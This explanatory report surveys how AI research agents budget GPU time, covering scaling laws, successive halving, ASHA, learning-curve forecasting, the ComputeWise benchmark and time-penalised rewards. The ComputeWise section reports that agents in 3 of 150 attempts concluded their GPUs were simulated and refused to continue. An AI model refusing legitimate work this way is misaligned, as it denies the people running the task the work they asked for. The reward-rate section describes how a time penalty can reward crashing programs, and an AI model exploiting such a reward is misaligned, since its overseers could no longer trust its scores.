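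Even a well-tuned law predicts reliably only over a limited range. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The laws' predictions were similar near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because their estimates of the constant term E differed. At small sizes the other terms are still large, so the runs contain little information about E, but at very large sizes E makes up almost all of the predicted loss.

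The researchers tested their method on whether a transformer, the standard design for language models, should normalise its signals before or after each layer's main computation, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle. They trained models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using less compute in total than five runs of a billion-parameter model. Normalising first was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes they tested, which matches current practice. The extrapolation to larger sizes was less clear, because normalising afterwards would eventually do better if each design had its own value of E, but not if both shared one. The small runs could not determine which assumption was right, so the researchers relied on the results close to the sizes they had tested and on how hard each design was to tune.

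These results apply to changes in the model, not in the data. Lourie and colleagues assume that two models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, and this held on the tasks they checked. The assumption fails when the training data differs, and predicting abilities directly is unreliable. Earlier work by Lourie found that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improved predictably with scale.

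### Why does post-training lack a cheap proxy?

Post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant, has no common measure like validation loss. Zhou and colleagues explain that its stages optimise losses on different scales. Fine-tuning lowers the error on worked examples, reinforcement learning raises a reward, and averaging the weights of two models involves no training loss. To compare recipes across these stages, an agent has to train the models and run the benchmarks.

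A recipe's effect also depends on the model it starts from. A round of reinforcement learning that helps a raw model may do nothing for one that has already been fine-tuned, and the best model after the first stage may not be the best starting point for the second. The recipe that does best in a pilot of one stage can therefore fall behind others once the later stages are complete. Researchers can fit curves that predict the result of more reinforcement learning under a fixed recipe, but Zhou and colleagues know of no stable law that holds when the recipe changes, as it does when an agent is searching for a better one.

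Shortening training does not shorten evaluation. For a typical reinforcement-learning job in the Athanor campaign, cutting training to a tenth would shorten the whole experiment from 122 minutes to about 36, because evaluation would still take 26. The pilot would therefore take 29% as long as the full run. If one idea in five is good, the pilot's results would have to be right about 68% of the time to break even, compared with 56% for a pilot that took a tenth as long as the full run. The agent could evaluate on fewer questions, but the scores would be noisier.

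### Which faults appear only at scale?

Some abilities emerge only in larger models, which *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* treats as a basic difficulty for pilots. If every small model scores at chance, the pilot cannot rank them, and a change that would damage the ability at full size looks harmless.

Other faults depend on memory limits or the number of GPUs, so a small pilot can miss them. A 26-layer nanochat model runs out of memory at a per-GPU batch size that works for smaller models. The BLOOM bug, which let copies of the same layers drift apart, had an effect only when training used several GPUs, so a single-GPU pilot could not have exposed it. Autoresearch's five-minute loop uses one GPU and leaves out distributed training.

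An agent can catch some of these faults with a different kind of pilot, which uses the full model and all its GPUs but trains for only a few steps. This pilot would reveal the memory error and, with the right checks, the BLOOM bug, which TrainCheck caught in the third step. It gives little information about whether the idea is any good, so the agent may also need a longer run of a small model. Neither pilot will expose a fault that appears only at full size after thousands of steps, so the agent can find that kind only by watching the full run.

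## When should a run be stopped before it ends?

An agent that watches a full run can stop it as soon as the results are enough to make the decision. Unlike a pilot, the run has the experiment's full size and final settings, so if the early results look good, the agent lets it continue and the time already spent counts towards the full result.

Suppose the agent judges each run a fraction f of the way through. As with the pilots, a share p of ideas is good, a full run costs c, and the agent continues a share t of the good ideas and stops a share s of the bad ones. The share of runs that continue is q = pt + (1 − p)(1 − s), and the expected cost per success is

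c[f + (1 − f)q] / (pt).

Accurate judgements (t = 0.9, s = 0.8) lower the expected time from 50 hours to 23 when a ten-hour run is judged after one hour and one idea in five is good. Weak judgements (t = 0.6, s = 0.5) lower it only to 47 hours, and a one-hour pilot with the same weak accuracy would raise it from 50 hours to 52.

### Successive halving

An early score means little unless the agent has something to compare it with. Successive halving trains many candidates side by side and repeatedly stops the worse ones. Karnin and colleagues devised it in 2013 for the general problem of finding the best of several options, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied it to choosing hyperparameters.

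The agent trains every candidate for a short time, ranks them by their current scores and stops the worse half. It trains the rest until they have run for twice as long, stops the worse half again, and repeats this until one candidate is left. The table shows this for 16 candidates whose full runs are 16 units long.

| Round | Candidates | Length reached | Units used if each round restarts | Units used if runs resume |
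|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Total | | | 80 | 48 |

Finishing all 16 candidates would take 256 units. Successive halving takes 80 if the agent restarts the survivors from scratch in each round, and 48 if it resumes these from training checkpoints. To resume a run faithfully, the agent has to save the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates), the random number generators and the data loader, as well as the model's weights.

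If one unit is an hour on one GPU, a single GPU would need almost eleven days to finish every candidate, but two days for successive halving with checkpoints. With 16 GPUs, both methods take 16 hours, because the winner still has to run to the end. Halving then saves no wall-clock time, but it does save 208 GPU-hours, enough for 13 more full runs.

### Hyperband and ASHA

With a fixed budget, an agent can give many candidates a short trial or a few candidates a long one. The better choice depends on how soon the early scores become informative. An agent can be sure which of two candidates will end with the lower loss only when each candidate's current loss differs from its final loss by less than half the gap between the two final losses. Trials therefore need to be longer when the final losses are close together or the losses level off slowly, and the agent rarely knows in advance whether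 either is the case.

*Hyperband* (Lisha Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by running successive halving several times with different starting lengths. Each of these runs is called a bracket. If the full length is 16 units and the field is halved at each round, the formula gives five brackets.

| Starting length | Candidates that reach each length | Units used if runs resume |
|---|---|---|
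| 1 | 16 reach 1, 8 reach 2, 4 reach 4, 2 reach 8, 1 reaches 16 | 48 |
| 2 | 10 reach 2, 5 reach 4, 2 reach 8, 1 reaches 16 | 46 |
| 4 | 7 reach 4, 3 reach 8, 1 reaches 16 | 48 |
| 8 | 5 reach 8, 2 reach 16 | 56 |
| 16 | 5 reach 16 | 80 |

Together the brackets test 43 candidates in 278 units, whereas finishing all 43 would take 688. The last bracket stops nothing early, which protects the search against misleading early scores, but running all five brackets takes almost six times as much compute as running the first one alone.

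On three image-recognition datasets, Hyperband found good settings more than 20 times faster than random search that trained every candidate to the end. On two of them, repeating only the bracket with the shortest starting runs did much better than using all of Hyperband's brackets. The networks were small, and good settings could be told from bad ones early in training.

Successive halving also leaves GPUs idle when some candidates train more slowly than others, because it can't rank a round until the slowest run finishes. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, gives an example with two workers and four trials, in which one worker sits idle until the other completes the round. Liam Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) introduced the asynchronous version, ASHA, in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*. Whenever a GPU becomes free, ASHA continues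 a run that ranks near the top of those that have reached the same length so far, or starts a new candidate if there is no such run. This also suits an agent that keeps coming up with ideas, because the agent doesn't need a complete list of candidates at the start.

ASHA continues some runs that a full ranking would have stopped. With n candidates in the first round, it makes roughly √n of these mistakes, or about 10% of 100 candidates but only 1% of 10,000. In one test, full training took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes. ASHA reached a target error in under 25 minutes with 25 workers, compared with about 700 minutes with one. The version that waits for each round to finish did significantly worse.

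By default, ASHA first stops runs after 1/256 of their full length. For a ten-hour run, that is a little over two minutes, so ASHA may stop the best candidates if they start slowly.

### Why does halving drop slow starters?

Suppose that after u units, candidate A has a loss of 2.5 + 0.5/u and candidate B has a loss of 2.3 + 1/u. After one unit, A has the lower loss, at 3.0 compared with 3.3 for B. The curves cross at 2.5 units, and by the end B has the lower loss, at 2.36 compared with 2.53 for A. If the other 14 candidates resemble A, successive halving drops B in the first round. Making the first cut at four units would keep B, but it would raise the total from 48 units to 128 if the agent still halves the number of candidates each time.

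Learning curves often cross in practice. The *LCDB 1.1* database (2025) records how the scores of many algorithms change as the training set grows. In a group of algorithms whose curves often crossed, successive halving that began with 16 training examples missed both of the top two candidates about 80% of the time.

Language model runs are even harder to judge early, because most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. The loss may then fall quickly, and by different amounts for different recipes. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual optimizer, with ten alternatives on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The loss curves of different optimizers could cross several times while the learning rate fell, so the researchers advise comparing optimizers only at the end of training. The best optimizer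 also depended on the length of the run. Muon did best in shorter runs, but two others did better when the models trained on eight times the standard amount of data.

An agent could give every candidate a short run in which the learning rate decays over a complete schedule. This makes the comparison fairer, but the runs are then only pilots, and the agent can't simply resume the winner.

### Predicting the rest of the curve

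Another way to protect slow starters is to rank runs by their predicted final scores. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a research agent that fits a curve to the loss every 30 seconds:

L(t) = a × t^(−b) + c.

Here t is the training time, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the run so far. In this formula c is the level the loss approaches, not the cost of a run. The agent extends the curve to the planned end and stops the run if the predicted score is worse than the best so far by more than a tolerance. The tolerance is a multiple of the standard deviation of past final scores, so runs get more leeway when those scores vary more. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) combines prediction with halving by stopping a fixed share of the candidates at preset points, choosing those with the worst predicted performance.

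In *LLMZero*, a language model looks at a plot of the current run against the best completed run every 15 minutes and decides whether to continue. It stopped 62.1% of the runs early and cut GPU use by an estimated 40–60%. That estimate doesn't show how many of the stopped runs would have beaten the best completed run.

Prediction takes extra compute if the predictor needs finished runs to learn from. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2025) simulated thousands of searches using recorded learning curves from models that predict clicks on advertisements. The predictor learned from 8 to 64 complete runs. For the same compute, ranking candidates by their current scores and keeping more of them to the end gave better results than using the predictor. When the search kept at least 32 of its 256 candidates to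 the end, it found the best one in all 100 trials. The predictor might do better if a laboratory already had suitable curves from earlier projects.

Language models can use a training run's settings and code, along with its curve so far, to predict the rest of the run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave 11 models the first fifth of each of 682 real runs. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining, the first and longest stage of language-model training, the best model's errors were 70% smaller than those from assuming that the loss would stop changing. The best curve-fitting program, which used only the curve, reduced errors by 66%. On the noisy rewards of reinforcement learning, the reductions were 43% for the best language model and 13% for the best curve-fitting program.

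The researchers then replayed ten groups of pretraining runs, continuing only the run in each group that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. On average, the gap between the chosen run's final loss and the group's best was at most 1% of the group's range of final losses. An agent that instead continued the runs with the lowest loss so far would have had to keep a quarter of the runs in one collection and half in the other to do as well. Using the forecasts took 33.5% less training compute than this in the first collection and 42.6% less in the second. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, however, the forecasts were no better than keeping the current leaders.

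Knowing the code helps when something will change later in the run. In another test, Zhao, Li and colleagues trained 72 small models. Half of them stopped updating some of their weights after the first fifth of training, the only part observed, so the early curves could not show the effect. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each picked the better run in all 36 pairs, while choosing whichever run was ahead at that point was right 46% of the time.

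Adding the complete curves of three similar past runs to GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions reduced its errors by 39%, so an agent has a good reason to store its logs with the settings and code.

None of the methods could reliably predict which runs would fail. At a rate of one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of the failures. An agent therefore still needs the checks for broken runs even if it can predict which healthy runs will do well.

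### Planned interim tests

An agent that compares recipes over many replicates can also stop once the difference is clear. But repeated testing makes false findings more likely. An agent that tests once at the usual 5% level will wrongly find a difference between two equally good recipes 5% of the time. If it tests at three equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the error rate rises to about 11%. Testing after every replicate raises it further.

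An agent that tests for a difference before all replicates have finished can limit false findings by fixing the number of tests in advance and making each one stricter. With three tests, a threshold of 1.67% for each keeps the overall chance of a false finding at or below 5%. If the difference is large, the agent can stop after a third of the replicates without weakening its conclusion.

In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave agents a problem of this kind, with 49 training runs available to compare three optimizers. The researchers' own schedule tests at three points and reaches an answer at the second, after 24 runs. Agents without help typically took twice as long.

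### How do agents spend their GPU time?

That problem is one of nine tasks in ComputeWise, a benchmark published in November 2026. In each task, an agent receives a question, the scripts and data to answer it, and four GPUs (eight in one task), which stay reserved until it answers. Pakhomov and colleagues score the agent by dividing its time to a correct answer by the time a careful schedule would take, so a score of 2 means the agent took twice as long.

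One attempt can occupy four GPUs for most of a day, so the researchers built a simulated GPU. The agent's script starts normally and loads its data on an ordinary processor. When the script reaches GPU work that matches a recorded run, the simulator waits as long as the original run took, then returns the original results without using a GPU. The results have to be realistic because the agent uses them to decide what to run next.

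The researchers repeated 194 of the jobs on real GPUs, and all 14 decisions about training speed matched the recordings. In 3 of 150 attempts, the agent concluded that the GPUs were simulated and refused to continue.

Four of the tasks use recorded tests of methods for compressing a language model's key-value cache, which stores information about earlier text for the model to use as it generates more.

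| Task | GPU-hours available | GPU-hours needed | Share of time needed | Unneeded | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a table of cache results, with the tests listed | 36.1 | 36.1 | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| Fill in the same table, without the list | 36.1 | 36.1 | 71% | 2% | 28% |
| Fill in a larger table on eight GPUs | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| Find cache methods within 2 points of the uncompressed model | 36.1 | 9.0 | 23% | 38% | 39% |
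| Choose among five optimizer set-ups, version A | 27.8 | 20.8 | 66% | 20% | 15% |
| Choose among five optimizer set-ups, version B | 27.8 | 20.8 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Choose among nine optimizers | 70.6 | 15.4 | 22% | 69% | 9% |
| Find the best of three optimizers with 95% confidence | 31.6 | 15.3 | 42% | 40% | 17% |
| Choose among seven ways to filter training data | 10.8 | 6.2 | 70% | 0% | 30% |

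Across eight models and 148 attempts, 52% of GPU time went to work needed for the answer, 22% went to unnecessary work, and 26% was idle. About a quarter of the attempts with a valid score took at least twice as long as the careful schedule.

These shares do not estimate how much GPU time research agents waste in general, because the researchers kept only designs in which agents wasted time and simple remedies did not help. Of the 28 realistic designs they tried, they dropped twelve because the agents wasted too little time.

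In the task with nine optimizers, the agent had to find one that took at most 25% longer to train than the baseline and reached a loss at least 0.005 lower than the baseline's after 1,000 steps. Eight of the nine could be ruled out within their first half hour. A careful engineer would have stopped those eight and finished only the ten runs that still mattered, which would have taken 4.0 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 available runs to the end, which took 19.0 hours. Its answer was correct, and its GPUs were busy 93% of the time. The tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520, or roughly $265 at the rental price that Zhou and colleagues used.

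The comparison is a little harsh, because the careful schedule relied on knowing which optimizer would pass. The task files also listed five runs for each optimizer, which an agent could take as a request to do all five. But even an agent that started all five runs for every optimizer, and stopped each run when its result could no longer matter, would have needed only 6.5 hours. It could have decided when to stop by comparing the log with the rule, without making any predictions.

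Slow data preparation also caused idle time. In the data-filtering task, the fastest and slowest attempts by Opus 5.5 ran the same 16 training jobs but took 1.74 and 3.68 hours. In the slow attempt, the agent prepared the data with a single processor task per recipe, and all four GPUs sat idle for two hours between groups of jobs.

### Why didn't simple instructions help?

Pakhomov and colleagues first asked agents to finish as fast as they could. The median score was 1.43, almost the same as the 1.44 for all attempts without help. The researchers also told agents to keep every GPU busy until all runs had finished, and gave them a scheduler that starts waiting jobs whenever a GPU is free.

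| Share of GPU time | No help | Told to keep GPUs busy | Given a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle while a job was ready to start | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Idle with nothing to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Unneeded work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |

Both remedies filled idle GPUs when a job was waiting, but little of the idle time occurred then. Most of it came at the end, when three GPUs had finished and the fourth was still running one long job. Neither remedy included guidance on which job to start first. In the two smaller cache tables, one test takes 8.1 hours and is near the end of the list. The best schedule starts it immediately, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 started it after a median of 4.0 hours without a remedy and more than 5 hours with either one.

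The instruction to keep GPUs busy also gave agents a reason to run everything. A scheduler can start jobs efficiently, but it doesn't identify which ones are needed to answer the question. In the task with nine optimizers, three of the six attempts without either remedy launched fewer than the 50 available runs. All twelve attempts with one of the remedies launched 49 or 50.

Pakhomov and colleagues cite two other projects that had similar trouble. In one, reminders about unused hardware lowered agents' scores on MLE-bench. In the other, a tool for running jobs in parallel made results worse.

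### A plan before the first job

The researchers then built a harness that makes the agent write a plan before it runs anything. In the plan, the agent quotes the decision rule, lists every job the answer might need, and guesses how long each will take. For each candidate, it also picks the quickest result that could rule the candidate out and marks that result as a check. The candidate's other jobs run only after it has passed its checks.

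An ordinary program then carries out the plan. It prioritizes jobs that a long chain of later work depends on, and corrects the agent's time estimates using the progress printed in the job logs. When a check finishes, the program wakes an agent and shows it the result next to the number the candidate has to beat. The agent decides whether to reject the candidate, and the program stops or cancels any jobs that are no longer needed.

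In one attempt at finding good cache methods, Sonnet 5.5 chose two short tests to check each method. After 30 minutes, one method had scored 59.96, which was outside the 2-point limit because the uncompressed model had scored 62.42. An agent rejected the method seven seconds later. The program stopped one of the method's tests and cancelled two more, including an 8.1-hour test. The whole task took 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours in an attempt without the harness.

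The researchers measured the improvement by taking each model's median score on each task and adding up the amounts above 1. Across five models, the harness removed 82% of this extra time. It removed about 90% for the three Claude models, 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. For every model except Astra, a typical attempt cost less than $15 in tokens, and the harness saved up to 57 GPU-hours. Astra's attempts cost between $18 and $183 in tokens, which could exceed the value of the GPU time saved.

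The harness failed mainly when the plan was poor. In the task that required 95% confidence, 21 of the 48 attempts by Claude models had plans with no interim tests, and 17 of those 21 ran all 49 training runs, taking more than twice as long as the careful schedule. Opus 5.5 planned interim tests in 15 of 16 attempts, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 never did. A plan with one test at the end is statistically sound, so the program did not change it.

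In the plans for the eight-GPU table, the estimate for the longest test was too low by a factor of 1.4 to 12 relative to the other estimates, so the program started that test too late in 45 of 47 attempts. Even with the correct length in the plan, the program would have started the test immediately in only 21 of the 47 attempts, because it also adjusted estimates using other, faster methods.

The wording of the question also led agents using OpenAI models to keep running a setup that had already failed on speed. They did this in 11 of 12 attempts at two tasks that asked for "each setup's mean".

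The researchers tuned the harness on the same nine tasks they used to test it, so it may save less on other tasks. They also knew every possible job in advance. An agent that invents each experiment after seeing the last result cannot list all its jobs beforehand, and nobody has tested the harness on that kind of search.

### Stopping a sound run by mistake

Agents also stop runs that they should have left alone. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (June 2026), Horstmann, Lin and colleagues asked agents to build software that analyses videos of fruit flies. Some of the tasks involved training neural networks. In four cases, an agent killed a training run after claiming that it had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it actually had.

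The agents had mistaken processor time for elapsed time. The standard command for listing processes reports processor time, which is added up across all cores. In one case it showed 458 minutes for a training run that had started 11 minutes earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the run had been going for 7.6 hours and was much too slow, so it killed the run and started again. The same line showed processor use of 4,273%, equivalent to about 43 fully busy cores, which would have explained the difference.

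At that ratio, a healthy ten-hour run would appear to have taken more than 17 days. A harness can prevent this mistake by reporting the wall-clock time since launch alongside the number of steps completed.

Agents were also inconsistent about how much evidence they needed before stopping a run. In another attempt, GPT-5.4 was training a network to locate points on a fly's body. It had planned 25 passes through the data but stopped after three because the error had levelled off at about 6.6 pixels. It then tried a different method and let it continue, even though the error after one pass was worse, at about 7.6 pixels. By the third pass the error had fallen to 5.0 pixels, lower than the first method's at the same stage. The agent never learned whether the first method would have improved with the remaining passes.

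Killing a sound run after 11 minutes wastes little time, but if an agent with 24 hours kills a sound ten-hour run after nine, it has time for only one more attempt.

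## Can an agent choose experiments with their cost in mind?

An agent saves more compute and time by skipping a run than by stopping it early. To decide which runs to skip, it can predict their results from the code or weigh each run's expected gain against the time it would take.

A prediction can screen ideas like a pilot run but takes only seconds, so it saves time if it is better than chance. Suppose one idea in five is good and a full run takes ten hours. If a predictor judges 61.5% of both good and bad ideas correctly, running only the ideas it predicts are good lowers the expected time per success from 50 hours to 35.

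### Ranking programs before running them

Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models can predict which of two programs will score higher without running them. They collected 895 working programs that agents had written for 26 data-science tasks and formed 18,438 pairs. For each pair, a model was given the task, a report on the data and both programs. It then predicted which program would score higher and gave a confidence level. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time.

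Much of the skill came from matching the program to the data. In a smaller test, accuracy was 56.7% with the task and code alone and 61.3% when the data report was added, while an irrelevant report made almost no difference. For one dataset with only about 5,500 examples, human judges chose a large neural network, which was likely to overfit, but the model correctly preferred a set of simple decision trees.

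Running both programs can also lead to the wrong choice. The program with the better validation score did better on the hidden test data in only 72.2% of pairs. The hours spent running them therefore added about 11 percentage points of accuracy over prediction, although a real run also produced a trained model. Prediction was less useful with more candidates. It picked the best of five programs 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

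Zheng and colleagues used these predictions to build FOREAGENT, a modified version of AIDE. To improve a program, FOREAGENT writes ten candidate changes, compares them in pairs using a confidence threshold of 0.7, and runs only the winner. The researchers gave both agents 12 hours on each of five scientific tasks and repeated every test three times. The table shows the average share of human contestants that each agent beat.

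| Task | AIDE | FOREAGENT |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the breakdown of vaccine RNA | 100% | 100% |
| Tell icebergs from ships | 47.5% | 53.1% |
| Predict pressure in a ventilator | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| Find cacti in aerial photographs | 69.8% | 87.7% |
| Detect cancer in tissue images | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Average | 69.5% | 73.9% |

FOREAGENT reached its peak performance in about a sixth of the running time. The gain in its final score is less certain, because four-fifths of it came from the cactus task. The paper reports this gain as 6%, a relative increase that corresponds to 4.4 percentage points.

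When FOREAGENT ran more of the candidates, the best two of each ten, its average fell to 64.2%, below AIDE's. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to noisy validation scores, since every extra run is another chance to keep a program that scored well by luck. But the results varied widely, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

A wrong prediction can also go unnoticed, because if the agent discards the best of ten candidates, it never runs that candidate.

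### Predicting what a run would print

A ranking doesn't show why a program would fail. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict everything a program would print, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. The model's input is the program, the installed software packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It first predicts what type of error will occur, if any, and the probability it assigns to that prediction serves as its confidence.

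On 1,700 programs that the model had not seen, all written for the 17 tasks in its training data, its predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model. The model predicted the validation score to within 5% for 78.1% of the programs that had one, but a simple guess based on past scores for the same task was that close 55.2% of the time. The scores of competing recipes also often differ by less than 5%, so the model may be better at telling broken programs from working ones than at finding the best of several good ones.

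At each step, AIDE wrote four candidates, and MLE-World's predictions helped it choose or construct one program to run. The researchers tried five ways of choosing, first with a real run every time and then with a confidence gate. With the gate, the agent runs the program only when confidence in the prediction is low, and otherwise uses the prediction instead. The gate treats predicted successes and failures differently, because a program that crashes usually does so within seconds, while a successful one trains to the end. For two of the five methods, the agent skipped the run for a predicted failure only if confidence was at least 0.83, but skipped it for a predicted success at a confidence of 0.50.

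The gate has two exceptions. The agent always runs a program that it expects to set a new best score, because the final submission needs a real result, and it never runs one that it expects to exceed the time limit.

The next table gives averages over 17 tasks with three 12-hour trials each. The score is the percentage of human leaderboard entries that the agent beat.

| How the agent uses predictions | Score, no gate | Score, gate | Hours of real runs, no gate | Hours of real runs, gate |
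|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE without predictions | 45.4 | – | 9.9 | – |
| Revise a candidate using predicted output | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Compare candidates in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Combine candidates into a new program | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Pick the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Pick the best score, with a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

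The confidence gate cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%. Most of the score differences could be due to chance. For example, the gate raised the first method's score by 4.1 points, with a standard error of 6.4. The choice of which runs to skip mattered. In a separate eight-hour test, the confidence gate used 19% less running time than a gate that skipped runs at random, with similar final scores.

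About 22% of the predicted outputs were wrong. An agent that trusts a wrong prediction may try to repair a fault that doesn't exist, or drop a program that would have scored well. A false prediction of a timeout is especially harmful because the agent never runs the program. The model was also least accurate at predicting timeouts, since running time depends on model and data size as well as the code. When it fails to predict a timeout, the agent can waste a full run. The scores in the table include the effects of these errors, and every method still did better on average than AIDE alone.

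These predictions required data from 497,056 real runs and 43 hours of training on eight H200 GPUs, or 344 GPU-hours. Such training makes sense for a laboratory that already has the logs. Accuracy fell to 53.3% on three tasks left out of training, so an agent in a new area of research would have to run more of its experiments.

### Score or score per hour?

An agent cannot determine whether an experiment is worth the time it takes from the predicted score alone, even if the prediction is perfect. Suppose an agent has two ideas to choose from, and its best model scores 70 points.

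| Experiment | Expected gain | Time | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 10 hours | 0.2 points |
| B | 0.5 points | 1 hour | 0.5 points |

An agent that considers only the score picks A, while one that considers gain per hour picks B. B is the better choice if the agent has more ideas like it, because ten of them would gain 5 points in the same ten hours. But if each new idea gains half as much as the one before, ten of them gain only about 1 point, and A is better.

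Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, built a mild preference for speed into an agent's search. After each run, MARS calculates the reward

R = G × (t/L)^w,

where t is the running time and L the time limit. G is the program's score on a scale from 0 for the worst program so far to 1 for the best. The exponent w is −0.07, so a slower program earns less. Cutting the running time in half raises the reward by 5%, and cutting it to a tenth raises it by 17%.

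In the example, suppose earlier scores ranged from 60 to 70. After both experiments succeed, A has the top score of 72, so its G is 1. B has 70.5, so its G is 10.5/12, or 0.875. B's shorter run multiplies its reward by 1.17 relative to A's, making B's reward about 3% higher. Without the time penalty, A would have the higher reward. The result also depends on the spread of earlier scores. If they had ranged from 69 to 70, B's G would be 0.5 and A's reward would be much higher than B's, even with the time penalty.

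MARS uses this reward to choose which program to improve next. This steers the search towards fast programs, but MARS has to run a program once to measure how long it takes.

On 22 tasks, Chen and colleagues got better results with a penalty exponent of −0.07 than with −0.15 or no penalty. The stronger penalty led the search to favour trivial programs that ran quickly. With the weaker penalty, 19.5% of the programs MARS tried improved on the best so far, compared with 16.1% with no penalty.

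### Charging for time

A more direct method is to charge each experiment for the time it uses. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, train a language model on the adjusted reward

r − ρδ,

where r is the ordinary reward, δ is the time used, and ρ is the reward the agent could earn per unit of time elsewhere. If ρ is 0.3 points per hour, A is worth 2 − 3 = −1 point and B is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points, so the agent should choose B. If the agent has few other good ideas and ρ is only 0.1, A is worth 1 point and B 0.4, so the agent should choose A. The choice changes at about 0.17 points per hour.

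The difficulty is that ρ depends on how well the agent chooses, which is what the training is meant to improve. A standard solution, called Dinkelbach iteration, is to start with a guess and correct it. Assume that the agent can repeat either type of experiment with the same gain:

1. With ρ = 0, A is worth 2 points and B 0.5. The agent picks A, which earns 0.2 points per hour.
2. With ρ = 0.2, A is worth 0 and B 0.3. The agent picks B, which earns 0.5 points per hour.
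3. With ρ = 0.5, A is worth −3 and B 0. The agent picks B again, so the process stops.

Tian and Yang prove that this process reaches the best possible rate in a finite number of steps if each rate is exact, and ends up near it if the errors are small. In practice, their method estimates ρ from the agent's past attempts, so it doesn't have to run a new set of slow experiments for every estimate.

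Penalizing programs for the time they use can reward crashing. A program that crashes on its first line earns no reward but uses almost no time, so it would score higher than a working program whose reward was smaller than its time penalty. Tian and Yang therefore penalize every failed program as if it had used the full time limit, and subtract a further 10 points. This removes the incentive to crash, although it greatly overstates the time that a quick crash wastes.

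Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, with a penalty for running time. For the same total running time, its average performance was 19.2% better than that of a model trained on scores alone, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. On a task of identifying who wrote horror stories, the model trained with the penalty wrote a simpler program that took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469, compared with 13 seconds and 0.727 for the other model's program.

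The second test was a contest to train a small language model to a target loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. The agent trained with a penalty for time used got 85.7% further below the target than the agent trained on the time to reach it. This percentage compares their distances below 3.28, and the difference in the loss itself is much smaller.

### Spending a shrinking budget

The value of an experiment also depends on how much of the budget is left, because its result can guide only the choices that come after it. An agent should therefore try varied ideas at first and concentrate on the best ones towards the end.

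Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, turned this into a rule. Their system keeps a tree of research plans, some tested and some not, and chooses a branch with a probability proportional to

Q^α, with α = min(1/r, 10),

where Q is the average score of the tested plans in the branch and r is the share of the budget that remains. Suppose one branch has an average of 0.8 and another 0.6. The system picks the better branch 57% of the time at the start, 64% when half of the budget is left, and 95% when a tenth is left.

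On 12 tasks that required agents to rediscover published AI findings, PrimeScientist averaged a score of 0.774 with 13.3 attempts per task, while a version of Karpathy's autoresearch loop averaged 0.702 with 27 attempts. This comparison used one search per task, and excluding a single task narrows the gap to 0.753 for PrimeScientist and 0.727 for the autoresearch loop. In a more careful comparison on six programming tasks, with three searches per task, both systems averaged 0.436. PrimeScientist used 21.6 attempts and the autoresearch loop used 28.4.

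Both systems had the same token budget, which did not include GPU-hours or wall-clock time. PrimeScientist made fewer attempts partly because it used 38% of its tokens for planning. That planning would still be worthwhile if the experiments were expensive. If each attempt used $22 of GPU time, the average for a job in the Athanor campaign, making 13.7 fewer attempts would save about $300 per task without increasing the token budget.

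Yu and colleagues tested the rule by changing only how the system chose plans. On eight tasks, the rule scored 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always choosing the best branch and 0.546 for choosing at random. Each figure comes from a single search per task. With a smaller model and two or three searches per task, the rule again had the highest average, but it came first on only three of six tasks.

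### Do agents budget well without help?

In PrimeScientist, a formula tracks the budget, and the agent that runs the experiments is not told how much is left. Agents that manage a budget themselves can spend too little or too much. Those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues left most of their credit unspent, while many in ComputeWise ran jobs they did not need.

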